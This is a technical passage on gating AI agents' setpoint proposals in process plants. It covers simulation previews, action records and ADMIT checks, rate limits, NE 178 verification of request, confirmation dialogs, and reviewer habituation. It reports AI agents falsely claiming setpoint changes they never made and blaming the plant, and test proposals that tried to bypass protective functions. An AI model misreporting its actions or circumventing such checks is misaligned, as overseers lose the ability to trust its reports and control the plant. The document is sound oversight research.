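Software can look for a repeated difference between the model and the plant. While the control loop holds the water tank steady, the leak doesn't show in the level, but the measured inflow stays 60 cubic metres an hour above the model's. The gate could hold proposals until someone explains the difference. A faulty flow meter would produce the same pattern, so some of these holds would be unnecessary. Showing the model's recent predictions beside the measurements would let the approver see the difference too. In *Schedulater*, Knudsen and Jakobsen worked with engineers and operators to design a tool that shows live production data alongside a physical model's predictions, although the tool is meant for scheduling operators' tasks.

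### Effects beyond the end of the preview

A 30-minute preview cannot show a trip three hours away. In scenario S06 of OperAItor, the earlier example of late harm, the reactor's hydrogen vent begins to fail at minute 10. In one run, the agent had no preview, and its changes led to a trip in the reflux drum at about 237 minutes. In another, a second call to the language model reviewed each proposal without running a simulation, and the plant stopped for the same reason at about 246 minutes. The vent had returned to normal at about 188 minutes in both runs.

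A preview made at minute 20 would have ended at minute 50 and shown no trip with the first change. It would have shown no trip without the change either, because the plant ran for about 178 minutes when nobody intervened. The approver would have had little basis for rejecting the change.

Short previews can still work if the software repeats them. In a third run of S06, the software simulated the agent's proposals for 30 minutes at a time and kept the plant running to the end of the scenario. The agent could make a new decision every five minutes, so later previews started closer to any developing problem. A human approver on that schedule could face 12 decisions an hour.

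The length of a test can mislead in the same way. S06 ended at about 248 minutes. If it had been slightly shorter, the run that stopped at 246 minutes would have counted as a success.

A longer preview would show more slow effects, but it takes longer to compute and its errors accumulate. If the water works' demand forecast is too low by 20 cubic metres an hour, the predicted level is 5 centimetres too high after one hour and 40 centimetres too high after eight. A compromise is to mark any variable that is still moving towards a limit when the preview ends. But in a large plant, many of these movements would be harmless, so approvers might start ignoring the marks.

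For a series of related changes, the gate could also keep a baseline from before the first one. This would reveal a gradual decline that the margin rule allows. The baseline becomes less reliable over time, though, because it describes the plant as it was before the changes, and new measurements can't correct it.

### The uncertainty behind a smooth curve

A single curve can look more certain than it is. If a preview shows a lowest level of 1.55 metres, which is above the alarm, a prediction 10 centimetres too high would mean the true level falls below it. The software can run the model many times with different values for demand, inlet capacity and starting level, then plot the range of results. It should use the same set of values for the runs with and without the proposed change, so that any difference between the two ranges comes from the change.

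The approver also needs a summary of the runs. "The level reaches the alarm in 40 of 100 runs with the change and 2 of 100 without it" is easier to act on than two overlapping bands on a trend chart. These figures are meaningful only if the assumed variation is realistic, and they don't cover effects that the model omits.

Repeated runs can take too long. In the OperAItor tests described above, simulation took about 94 seconds per decision. Twenty variations, run one after another on the same computer, would take 31 minutes, which is longer than the period they predict. Gill and colleagues suggest running simulations in parallel or using simplified models, but parallel runs need more computers and simplification can add to the mismatch. Also, if the predicted range is so wide that it crosses an alarm for almost every proposal, right and wrong proposals look the same.

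### Studies of operators using predictions

Researchers have tested predictive displays with operators for decades, but usually to help them control a process themselves. The studies described here measure control performance, speed or workload, or report on display design. None compares how often people reject a wrong proposal with and without a preview. The studies can therefore suggest how to design a preview, but they don't show how well it protects against approving a wrong proposal.

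In *Developments in Predictive Displays for Discrete and Continuous Tasks*, Goillau (1978) found overwhelmingly favourable evidence for predictive displays, mostly from simulated military systems and vehicles, but few real applications. Goillau's own experiments included one on a simulated chemical reactor and one on a partly simulated reactor with real equipment and experienced operators. In the partly simulated experiment, Goillau measured chemical conversion, deviation in the predicted variable and calculated profit. An operator can do well on all three measures without having to judge someone else's proposal.

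Ten years later, Lau, Bernard and colleagues (1988) studied predictive displays on a working reactor, the 5-megawatt research reactor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Experimental Evaluation of Predictive Information as an Operator Aid* reports that predictive graphs helped operators control the reactor's power. The team designed five displays, which combined present values, rates of change and predictions in different ways.

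Some of the benefit of a predictive display may come from showing the past more clearly. *The Application of Project control Techniques to Process Control* (Parush, Shtub and Shavit, 2001) reports an experiment in which people detected and handled faults in a simulated power plant. They responded significantly faster with displays organised around time, whether or not the displays included predictions. An approval screen should therefore show the last few hours of the tank's level as well as the next few.

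Operators also use rates of change to anticipate problems. They usually have to infer these rates from the slope of a trend, according to *Comparing Rate-of-Change Cues in Trend Displays for a Process Control System* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2011). A preview could print the rate beside the curve, such as "falling 0.25 metres an hour".

Predictions have helped in other fields where effects lag behind actions. *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving* reports that when people remotely drove a simulated ground vehicle with a half-second delay, a predictive display increased their speed by 29% and reduced their deviation from the path by 35%, compared with the same delay and no prediction. A driver finds out almost at once whether a prediction was right, whereas an approver at the water works may wait until the evening.

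Trujillo (1998), in *Pilot Mental Workload with Predictive System Status Information*, notes that pilots strongly prefer to have predictions about their aircraft's systems. The experiment compared showing no prediction, showing that a value was changing abnormally, and showing the time until it would reach an alert range. The time display would be a compact addition to an approval screen, but approvers' preference for it would be only weak evidence that it helps them catch more errors.

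Model predictive control is the closest established technology to an AI system that proposes setpoints. It uses a process model to predict the effects of possible moves, then chooses moves that coordinate many loops. Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues studied the displays that operators used to supervise it in *The MPC elucidator* (2002), and redesigned them to make the controller's behaviour easier to understand. The original displays spread tables of numbers over several pages and did not support monitoring, diagnosis or control well. An approver faces a similar difficulty if the predicted level is on one page and the alarm limit is on another.

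Even with everything on one plot, an approver could look at the tank's predicted level and miss the point where it crosses the alarm line, much as some AutoCAMS students missed a contradiction in readings they had opened. The gate should mark that point and state the result in words, such as "low alarm at 20:20 with this change; no alarm without it".

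## Evidence records and automatic checks before the human decision

A simulation preview estimates what a proposed change would do, but it doesn't show whether the AI system had sound evidence for the change or permission to make it. Software can check both before the proposal reaches the approver if the AI system submits its reasons in a form the software can look up. Free-text explanations can't be checked this way, and their effect on people's decisions can make approval less reliable.

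### Explanations and action records

Suppose the AI system at the water works writes, "Demand is low and electricity is cheap until 06:00, so raising the tank to 3.4 metres is safe." The approver can judge only whether this sounds reasonable. An action record splits the proposal into separate entries, and software can compare many of them with the plant's data. The fields below follow Misra and colleagues' list for such a record, and the entries are invented.

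| Field | Entry | What software can check |
|---|---|---|
| Action | LIC-204 setpoint, 3.0 → 3.4 m | The loop exists and the value is in range |
| Diagnosis | No fault, spare capacity overnight | No active alarm contradicts it |
| Evidence | Level 3.0 m, sensor LT-204, 21:52 | The historian holds that reading for that time |
| Checks performed | Loop in automatic, second sensor agrees | The loop's mode and the second reading |
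| Authority | May propose setpoints | The AI system's permissions |
| Confidence | 0.9 | The figure meets the required minimum |
| Way back | Return the setpoint to 3.0 m | The old value is still permitted |
| Audit trail | Record number, model version, time | Nothing is missing |

In Vyas and Mercangöz's acetone-plant experiments, ordinary software, not the language model, assembles a ledger of current measurements, alarms, pump states and trends. The software links the entries with codes computed from their contents, so that any later alteration would show. A record may cite the ledger as evidence, but the language model's own diagnosis counts only as a hypothesis and doesn't satisfy a requirement for evidence.

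This separation matters because AI agents misreport what they have seen and done. In at least 4 of the 14 live runs in *Narrow and Deep*, agents reported setpoint changes that had never happened. In one run, an agent issued no command for over three hours but reported five changes, and claimed to have read back the values for four of them. When it noticed that the setpoint hadn't moved, it attributed this to the plant.

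A matching citation proves only that a reading came from the sensor. If LT-204 has stuck at 2.5 metres, the ledger also contains 2.5 metres and the record passes. An AI system can also write "second sensor agrees" without having compared anything, and the entry will pass if software checks only that the record contains those words, so the gate should compare the sensor readings itself.

### Effects of explanations on what people accept

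In recent experiments, explanations have mostly made people more willing to accept advice, though designers often add them hoping that a weak argument will help reviewers notice a wrong proposal. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised acceptance of correct AI advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. At an approval gate, that would mean reviewers reject fewer correct proposals but don't stop more wrong ones.

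Other results are less favourable. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied on the AI system more when it gave explanations, and in an exploratory analysis, much of the increase came from cases where its prediction was wrong. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people saw the AI system's answer first and its explanation afterwards. They were right 49.8% of the time after the answer and 48.8% after the explanation, although their confidence had risen.

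Explanations may also take attention away from the evidence. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), eye tracking showed that participants looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were deciding on. They welcomed the explanations but accepted about as many suggestions as before. An approver who reads a well-written explanation might likewise spend less time on the tank's level trend.

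Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of explanations and sources separately in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people difficult yes-or-no questions with prepared answers from a fictional AI system. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, clickable sources, both or neither. The table presents each answer as a proposal and adds the sensitivity, d′, calculated from the two rates.

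| What accompanied the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% | 32.8% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 31.8% | 26.6% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 23.1% | 20.1% | 0.10 |

Without sources, people rejected right answers more often than wrong ones, because the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people less likely to reject any answer, right or wrong. Sources alone led people to reject more wrong answers and fewer right ones, but adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the increase in rejected wrong answers.

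Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the answer they were given was wrong, participants reached the right answer 37.0% of the time if they opened a source and 24.2% of the time if they didn't. Those who opened sources may have been more careful anyway. The sources were also real and mostly relevant, which an AI system's citations may not be.

Explanations sometimes exposed an error. Participants accepted 83.3% of wrong answers when the explanation was consistent, compared with 69.7% when it contradicted itself. An approver can look for such contradictions, but a fluent AI system may produce few.

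None of these participants were plant operators, who may recognise a false claim about their own equipment. The results still support showing the evidence directly. Kim and colleagues suggest placing sources above explanations. A gate can also display the cited reading itself, with its time and the second sensor's value, so that the approver doesn't have to open the source.

### The gates from T0 to T4

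The ADMIT framework (Admissible Decisions for Machine Interventions) checks an action record in five stages, T0 to T4. Vyas and Mercangöz built a version for their simulated plant and tested it on 20 deliberately inadmissible proposals. It blocked 12, and most of the examples here come from those 12.

T0 checks whether the record is complete and valid, including whether the requested action is on the plant's list. It stopped four test proposals to bypass a protective function, which no AI system may do at this plant.

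At T1, the software looks up the cited evidence and checks that it is the kind the action requires. Opening the reactor's blowdown valve, for example, requires evidence about pressure. The software stopped six proposals for blowdown or emergency cooling because they lacked the required evidence.

T2 checks the hazard given in the record. None of the test proposals failed this check, but T2 should stop a proposal for the leaking reflux drum if, for example, its record gave poor product quality as the hazard while the drum was approaching its low-level trip. Misra and colleagues require the record to show enough understanding to justify the action, or else to pass the decision to someone with more authority. They don't require a complete diagnosis at this stage.

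T3 covers authority, operating mode, procedure, confidence and how to reverse the change. Two proposals failed because they changed setpoints without the prescribed steps, which include confirming that the loop is in automatic and that someone has verified the measurement. The rules also depend on the plant's state and forbid all setpoint changes after a trip.

T4 runs the 30-minute simulation and applies the margin rule described in the previous section. A proposal to lower the leaking drum's level setpoint could have passed every earlier gate, with a real loop, a genuine reading, the right hazard and a complete procedure. The plant tripped 13 minutes after the leak began, so the simulation would have crossed the trip limit and T4 would have rejected the change.

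The test agent's other eight proposals passed the gates. Vyas and Mercangöz don't treat 12 out of 20 as an estimate of how the gates would handle proposals in general. They also point out that the rule-based gates test compliance with a written policy, which may be wrong.

### Why a high score cannot make up for a failed gate

A proposal that fails any gate from T0 to T4 is ineligible, however well it does at the others. Misra and colleagues calculate a total score only for proposals that pass all five:

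total = 0.15 × evidence + 0.15 × hazard + 0.20 × admissibility + 0.30 × consequences + 0.20 × usefulness

Suppose the AI system at the water works proposes a sensible new alarm limit but has permission to change only setpoints. The proposal scores 0 for admissibility and 1 for everything else, which would total 0.80. A permitted setpoint change that scores 0.75 on every item would total 0.75, so ranking by total would put the forbidden change first. Under Misra and colleagues' rule, the forbidden change gets no total, because accurate evidence about the tank doesn't change what the AI system is permitted to do.

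This strictness causes false rejections. If each of the five gates wrongly stopped 3% of correct proposals, independently of the others, together they would stop about 14%. In the simulated plant, ADMIT rejections often came from faults in the record, such as procedure steps in the wrong order or citations to evidence missing from the ledger. The proposed action may still be good, so in the later runs Vyas and Mercangöz let the AI system correct its record and resubmit the same action.

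### Limits on range, step and rate

Even without an action record, software can compare the proposed number with fixed limits and with the loop's recent changes. The limits and examples below are for the water works' tank, whose setpoint starts at 3.0 metres.

| Check | Limit | A proposal it would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute limits | 2.0 to 3.5 m | 34 m, typed for 3.4 m |
| Step size | 0.5 m at once | 3.0 → 2.2 m |
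| Hourly change | 0.6 m | A cut of 0.3 m, forty minutes after one of 0.4 m |
| Cumulative change | 0.8 m from the last reviewed setpoint | The ninth cut of 0.1 m in a row |
| Waiting time | 30 minutes between changes | A second change after 5 minutes, before the level has responded |

The starting point for the cumulative limit matters because, if the count restarted every midnight, one cut of 0.1 metres a day would lower the setpoint to the absolute minimum in ten days without ever reaching the limit.

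Small steps also reduce the harm from a wrong change that gets through. Lowering the leaking drum's setpoint by 10 kilomoles would raise the product flow by about 120 kilomoles an hour. A step limit of 2 kilomoles would still allow a change in the wrong direction, but the flow would rise by only about 24 kilomoles an hour, and operators would have more time to notice the mistake. The limit would also slow a correct response to a fault, so a plant may need wider limits for some emergencies.

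*Narrow and Deep* reports that such checks refused 25 of the 61 commands that reached them on the real air-drying plant. Fifteen named a setpoint that wasn't on the list allowed for that run, nine exceeded the cumulative limit and one was too large a step. The researchers hadn't told the agents which setpoint they could change or what the limits were, so this isn't an error rate. Eleven of the refused commands were for the chilled-water setpoint, which the plant's own guidance recommends adjusting together with the supply-air setpoint.

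The cumulative limit also restricted what the agents could achieve. They were asked to warm the chamber by about 0.6 °C, but each degree added to the supply-air setpoint warmed it by only 0.15 to 0.2 °C. The permitted 3 °C of cumulative change therefore allowed a rise of about 0.5 °C, which was within the accepted band of 0.3 to 0.9 °C but below the target. Engineers who set such limits need to know how strongly the plant responds, or they may rule out the change they want.

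### Requests from outside the control system

An AI system often runs on a company network or in the cloud, where it can read plant data but shouldn't write to the controllers. NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in the process industries, has a recommendation for this case, NE 178, known as Verification of Request. Zhao, Schoon and colleagues (2026), in *An Edge–Native Industrial Verification of Request System*, built a version on a single computer at the boundary of the control network. A request passes through six steps:

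1. Authentication and authorisation: the software confirms who sent the request and whether that sender may change this kind of setting.
2. Request verification: yes-or-no rules test whether the request is complete and valid, and one failure rejects it.
3. Mapping: the software translates a general request, such as "raise the east tank", into specific settings in the control system.
4. Propagation: the request waits in a queue, ordered by priority.
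5. Acceptance: the software checks whether the plant is ready for the change now.
6. Mapping verification: the software calculates the new values and tests them against the permitted ranges.

According to Valve World Expo's *Newly published NE178 NAMUR Open Architecture Verification of Request*, the sender receives feedback on the request's progress that doesn't reveal the plant's internal details. This protects confidential information, but an AI system that learns only that its request failed has little basis for revising it.

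Steps 5 and 6 can depend on the state of the plant, unlike fixed limits. Pakala and Diedrich (2024), in *Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept*, demonstrate this on a water tank. When an outside application asks to close the inlet valve, their software rejects the request if the water is below the midpoint between its minimum and maximum levels, even though "closed" is always a valid valve position. If a request changes several settings, the software makes all the changes or none.

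Verification of Request applies rules that the plant's owner writes in advance, and nobody reviews individual requests, so it is not an approval gate. Pakala and Diedrich report that a draft of NE 178 calls for efforts to automate acceptance and keep people out of it. The procedure could still do the preliminary work for a gate if a person reviews the request at the right point in the sequence.

Suppose an outside service sends the water works a request to raise the tank's setpoint by 10%. If the setpoint is 3.0 metres, the new value would be 3.3. If another change raises the setpoint to 3.3 while the request is in the queue, the new value would be 3.63 metres and fail the range check. After a smaller change, the request could pass with a value nobody expected. The approver should therefore see the request after step 6, as "3.0 → 3.3 metres", and the software should repeat steps 5 and 6 just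 before writing that exact value.

### Five validators on the same faults

To compare ways of checking an AI system's actions, Vyas and Mercangöz ran agents through 20 fault scenarios on their simulated acetone plant. Ten scenarios had one fault, such as a failed pump, and ten had two or three. Without agents, the plant stopped in 18 of the 20 scenarios. Each fault that would stop the plant lasted at least ten minutes past the point when the plant would stop, so an agent had to act before that point to keep it running.

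All the agents' commands first passed a basic check that the plant could carry them out. The researchers then compared five arrangements:

- No validation: the software carries out the first workable command.
- Second-model judge: another call to the same language model approves or rejects the proposal.
- Digital twin: a 30-minute simulation looks for a full recovery, and otherwise for the best improvement on doing nothing.
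- T0–T3: the ADMIT gates without simulation.
- T0–T4: the same gates with simulation.

An agent had up to four attempts at each decision. If all four failed, the judge and the ADMIT arrangements made no change, but the digital twin could still carry out the most helpful proposal it had tested.

The agents ran on GPT-5 nano and three smaller, freely downloadable language models: Qwen3 8B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2 3B. GPT-5 nano ran under two schedules. In one, it could make a new decision every five minutes while the fault lasted. In the other, which all four models used, the agents made a decision only after a new fault, a serious new alarm or another pump failure. The software also diagnosed faults and explained rejections differently under the two schedules.

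The table gives the number of plant stops in 20 scenarios. The figures in brackets are savings, in thousands of dollars, compared with having no agents.

| Model and schedule | No validation | Second-model judge | Digital twin | T0–T3 | T0–T4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 (179) | 11 (135) | 5 (260) | 5 (259) | 6 (237) |
| GPT-5 nano, event-driven | 7 (233) | 6 (245) | 7 (232) | 5 (265) | 7 (237) |
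| Qwen3 8B, event-driven | 7 (235) | 7 (235) | 7 (234) | 8 (209) | 7 (238) |
| Mistral 7B, event-driven | 7 (235) | 7 (235) | 7 (234) | 7 (235) | 7 (238) |
| Llama 3.2 3B, event-driven | 13 (109) | 15 (70) | 12 (131) | 7 (235) | 9 (197) |

The savings depend on assumed prices, including the $20,000 charge per stop. The 20 scenarios without agents lost $399,000 compared with a plant with no faults, and the 18 stops account for $360,000 of that loss.

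Most of the improvement came from having an agent. In three of the five rows, unvalidated agents reduced the stops from 18 to 7, and validation changed that number by at most two. Validation mattered more when the agent was weak or could intervene repeatedly. Across all five rows, which mix different settings, there were 43 stops in 100 runs without validation, 46 with the judge, 38 with the digital twin, 32 with T0–T3 and 36 with T0–T4.

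With repeated decisions, the judge raised the number of stops from 9 to 11 for GPT-5 nano and from 13 to 15 for Llama. On the event-driven schedule, it lowered the number from 7 to 6 for GPT-5 nano and made no difference for the other two models. Its instructions sensibly required it to check that the action addressed the suspected fault, moved the process in the right direction, stayed away from trip limits and was proportionate to the problem. But it didn't simulate the action's effects, and because the same model had written the proposal, it could repeat the same mistake. With repeated decisions, it approved some actions that preceded trips and rejected others that might have prevented them.

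Llama's large improvement under T0–T3 may have little to do with catching wrong proposals. In the four scenarios where a single pump failed, the agent did nothing without validation, but with the gates in place it started the standby pump within two and a half minutes. These scenarios could account for four of the six stops avoided. Filling in a structured record and receiving specific reasons for each rejection may have led the model to an action it would otherwise have missed. The T0–T3 arrangement also had its own planning step, so the experiment can't separate these effects.

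GPT-5 nano and Llama had more stops with simulation added to the gates (T0–T4) than without it (T0–T3) in all three of their rows. T4 can reject an imperfect action that is still better than no action, and if every attempt fails, the plant gets no help. The differences are small, so they could also be due to chance.

Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination once, so a repeat could change many of these counts. The perfect copy of the plant favours both arrangements that use simulation, and because the clock was paused, the results don't reflect the effects of slow decisions. Qwen with T0–T4 averaged 6.6 minutes per decision, and the plant keeps running for only slightly longer than that after the pump that returns liquid to the column fails.

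No person approved anything in these runs, so the results are evidence about what checks can do before a proposal reaches an approver, but not about what the approver would add.

### What a person can add to the checks

One objection to human approval is that the person adds nothing, whether the automatic checks are good or bad. Good checks have already stopped the wrong proposals, and if the checks are bad, the person can't do better than they did because the person has only the same record to go on.

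The first half is partly true. Take the earlier example of 1,000 proposals, 20 of them wrong, and suppose the checks stop 16 of the wrong ones and none of the right ones. Approvers who catch 60% of the remaining wrong proposals and reject 5% of the right ones would stop about 2.4 more wrong changes and falsely reject 49 right ones. If each wrong change would cost $20,000, the approvers save money only if a false rejection costs less than about $980, compared with $4,900 without the checks. Wrong proposals that pass good checks are probably harder to recognise than the rest, which would lower the approvers' catch rate and push the threshold below $980.

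The judge's results give some support to the second half. The judge reviewed proposals using the same information and way of reasoning as the proposer, and it made little difference or did harm. A person who reads only the AI system's record is in a similar position, but people can do better when they use other evidence. In the AutoCAMS experiment, nearly all the students without an aid correctly diagnosed the fault that misled many of those with one.

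So the dilemma fails if the approver knows something that isn't in the record. Suppose the AI system at the water works proposes raising the tank's setpoint, and the record passes every automatic check. The operator knows that a technician is working at the inlet valve, or that LT-204 has been unreliable since Tuesday and its replacement arrives tomorrow. Nobody has entered either fact in the control system. The operator can therefore reject the proposal for a reason that no check of the record could find, and rejecting for a specific reason like this should cause few false rejections.

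Operators at the air-drying plant in *Narrow and Deep* have accumulated such knowledge. They know that one humidity sensor in the chamber reads high and disregard it, and they keep a journal of incidents and lessons. When the AI agents could consult the journal only by searching it, they did so in 4 of 80 diagnosis trials. In two tasks, removing the relevant lesson from the agents' instructions lowered their scores from 0.885 to 0.642 and from 1.019 to 0.856, although they could still search for the journal entry.

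The same experiment weakens the case for relying on people's memories. Putting the journal entry into the agents' instructions brought the scores back to 0.922 and 1.023. If a fact is recorded where software will use it, the approver doesn't have to remember it. The water works could let technicians mark a sensor as faulty or a valve as under repair, and then hold every proposal that depends on the marked equipment. NE 178's acceptance step can work this way. Pakala and Diedrich give the example of refusing a request because the staff needed to monitor it are absent.

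Recording everything isn't realistic, since a technician may start work before updating the system. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that their framework only partly captures tacit local knowledge, so the approver has to be someone who has that knowledge. An operator who took part in the shift handover may know about an unreliable sensor, while an engineer approving changes for six sites from a central office probably doesn't.

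The approval screen can help by listing what the software has not checked. A column of passed checks might only reassure the approver. Programmers in the silent-defect study were similarly confident in faulty code that had passed its tests. An entry such as "Not checked: work in progress at the inlet valve" draws the operator's attention to something they may know about.

It may also help to question the operator before showing them the AI system's reasons. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports better accuracy from combining independent human and AI judgements than from giving people the AI system's advice. The gate could first display the question "Is anyone working on this tank, or is any of its equipment faulty?" so that the operator answers from what they know about the tank before reading an argument for the proposed change.

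## Confirmation dialogs and repeated approval

After reading the evidence, the approver has to release the change by clicking a button, typing a number or giving a reason. Designers sometimes make this step harder in the hope of catching errors, but whether that works depends on whether the error is what psychologists call a slip or a mistake. A slip is an action the person didn't intend, such as approving the proposal for the west tank when they meant the east tank. A mistake is an intended action based on wrong judgement, such as accepting 3.4 metres because a stuck sensor makes the tank look half empty.

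### What "Are you sure?" can catch

An "Are you sure?" dialog prompts people to compare what they did with what they meant to do. An approver who clicked on the wrong tank may notice and cancel, but one who trusted the stuck sensor will answer yes, because the dialog gives no new information about the sensor and appears just after they have made up their mind.

Operators can also miss slips when the confirmation question is vague. A refinery operator meant to lower the temperature of a catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products, from 982 to 980 °F. The operator typed 908 and pressed Enter, and the control system closed valves so quickly that the flow in one pipe reversed. "Are you sure?" might not have helped, since the operator presumably thought the entry was 980. "Lower the temperature by 74 °F?" would have made the slip much easier to see.

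The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives similar advice in NUREG-0700, *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (revised by O'Hara and Fleger, 2020), which covers the review of control-room interfaces. The guidelines call for confirmation before an extensive change, particularly one that is hard to reverse. If the old value isn't already on the screen, the display should show the old and new values before the user confirms. The message should also name what will change, so "CONFIRM deletion of entire FEEDWATER file?" is better than "CONFIRM DELETE". The guidelines also cover automation systems and soft controls, which operators work through a screen.

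Operators can get used to confirming changes automatically, even when the confirmation is well worded. Some chemical plants made operators press Enter once to display an entry for checking and again to accept it. New operators soon learned to press Enter twice. Putting the second button elsewhere on the screen makes this harder, though people can learn that movement too.

At an approval gate, the AI system chooses the value, so the approver may have no earlier intention to compare the confirmation with. They can still make slips, such as selecting the wrong item in a queue. A request can also appear under the cursor just as the approver clicks on something else. The software can prevent an accidental approval by ignoring clicks on the request for the first second after it appears. It can also respond when the approver releases the button, so that they can move off it after pressing it by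 accident.

### Forms of confirmation

The table compares five ways to accept a proposal. The times are rough estimates for one setpoint and exclude time spent reading the evidence.

| Form | Error it can catch | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Single click | None | 1 second |
| Select, then confirm | The wrong proposal or the wrong button | 3 seconds |
| Retype the value | The same slips, and a misread number | 5 to 10 seconds |
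| Give a reason | An approval the person cannot justify | 20 to 60 seconds |
| State an expected value or direction first | A change in the wrong direction or of an implausible size | 30 seconds to 2 minutes |

A single click suits a change that is easy to reverse and has little effect. Selecting and then confirming works better if the second screen shows something to compare the new value with. At one process plant, operators update the safety system's values every month in a table that also shows the current value and the permitted minimum and maximum. They then open a separate page to transfer the new values. If an operator entered 34 instead of 3.4, the three numbers beside it would make it look wrong.

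Retyping forces the approver to look at each digit, but people can copy digits without thinking about what they mean. Some AutoCAMS students opened the right reading and still couldn't report what it showed. Asking for the size of the change would require a little more thought, because an approver who has to type "31 metres" for a change from 3 to 34 is likely to stop. The software should compare the entry with the proposal and leave the setting unchanged if they differ, so that retyping doesn't bring back the typing errors that the gate removed. The case for retyping rests more on reasoning than on experiments with approvers.

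Requiring approvers to give a written reason can expose approvals that nobody can justify, and it leaves a record for later investigators. But an approver can paste in the AI system's own explanation or type "OK". Asking "Which reading did you check, and what was it?" is more useful because the software can check the answer against the process historian. An approver with dozens of requests may still copy the first number on the screen.

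### Deciding before seeing the AI system's value

An approver who decides what the change should be before seeing the proposal can compare the two. At the water works, the gate could show the tank's level and recent trend, state the aim of storing cheap water overnight, and ask whether to raise, lower or keep the setpoint. It would show the AI system's proposed value only after the approver answered. If the approver answered "raise" and the proposal was to lower the setpoint to 2.6 metres, the software would hold the proposal until someone explained the disagreement.

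In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this idea with 199 people who chose lower-carbohydrate ingredients for meals with help from an AI system. Some had to choose before seeing its advice, while others had to wait for the advice or ask for it. Taken together, these designs made people rely less on wrong advice than they did when the advice and an explanation appeared straight away. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most, so a plant that chooses its screen by operator preference might reject the most protective one.

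In a study of 19 veterinary radiologists, *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) found that those who recorded their own reading of an X-ray before seeing the AI's agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. At an approval gate, the same effect would lead reviewers to reject more wrong proposals but also more correct ones, which would change their criterion without necessarily improving their sensitivity.

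Software can compare the approver's answer with the proposal without asking the approver to decide which is right. Suppose operators' expected setpoints for the tank vary around the best value with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, and the software holds any proposal that differs from the operator's answer by more than 0.4 metres. If the variation follows a normal distribution, the rule would hold about 5% of correct proposals, 84% of proposals that were wrong by 0.6 metres, and 16% of those wrong by 0.2 metres. The method therefore works best for large errors, and it depends on operators having a fairly consistent idea of the right value.

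The method won't expose an error that the operator shares, such as trust in the stuck level sensor. It is also harder to use for tuning values, because few operators would have an expected value for Kp. For those, the gate could ask the operator whether the loop should respond faster or slower, or it could send the proposal to a control engineer.

### Habituation and rare errors

People respond less to a signal that keeps appearing without consequences, which psychologists call habituation. Drug safety alerts are a well-known case. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006), a review of earlier studies, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. Many of those overrides were correct, because the alerts often didn't apply to the patient. But a clinician who has correctly dismissed 30 alerts may dismiss the next one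 without reading it.

People miss more targets when targets are rare, even when they are actively searching. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures that resembled baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. An AI system that is usually right creates similar conditions at an approval gate, although judging a setpoint differs from finding a tool in a picture.

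Some of these misses may be slips. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, found that the effect of rarity largely disappeared when people could correct their last answer. They had got used to pressing "nothing there" and sometimes pressed it just as they noticed the target. In later experiments with harder pictures, many misses remained even when people could correct their answers. A short delay between approval and writing the change, with a visible cancel button, could therefore help an approver who notices a problem just after clicking, but not one who never notices it.

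### Approval rates in AI coding tools

The closest large-scale figures to what an approval gate would log come from AI coding tools. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command. In *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), Anthropic warned that constant clicking leads to "approval fatigue" and introduced fixed boundaries within which the agent could work without asking. Anthropic later reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users accept 93% of prompts, and in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that they accept 97%.

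These rates don't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. If 2% of proposals were wrong, a perfect approver would accept 98%. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. That figure can include people who just wanted a different approach, but it suggests that users give more thought to a plan than to one command among hundreds.

For its 2026 article on auto mode, Anthropic also measured how often people catch a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

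An automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). Of the 116 it allowed, people stopped 6. If the two had worked in sequence, human review would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%. This is a poor result for human approval after automatic checks, but the testers worked in an artificial environment and lacked an operator's local knowledge. Anthropic also published the figures to support replacing permission prompts with its automatic check. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure before they are made.

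The article doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. If they refused 3% of them, as ordinary users did, their sensitivity (d′) would be about 0.9 early in the session and 0.2 after 50 prompts. If they also refused fewer harmless commands as the session went on, part of the decline would come from a growing reluctance to refuse any command.

Reviewers of AI-written code also come to approve more of it, but more slowly, over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews of AI agents' pull requests by 400 repeat reviewers. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews asking for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest. Approval of human-written code in the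 same projects did not rise over that period.

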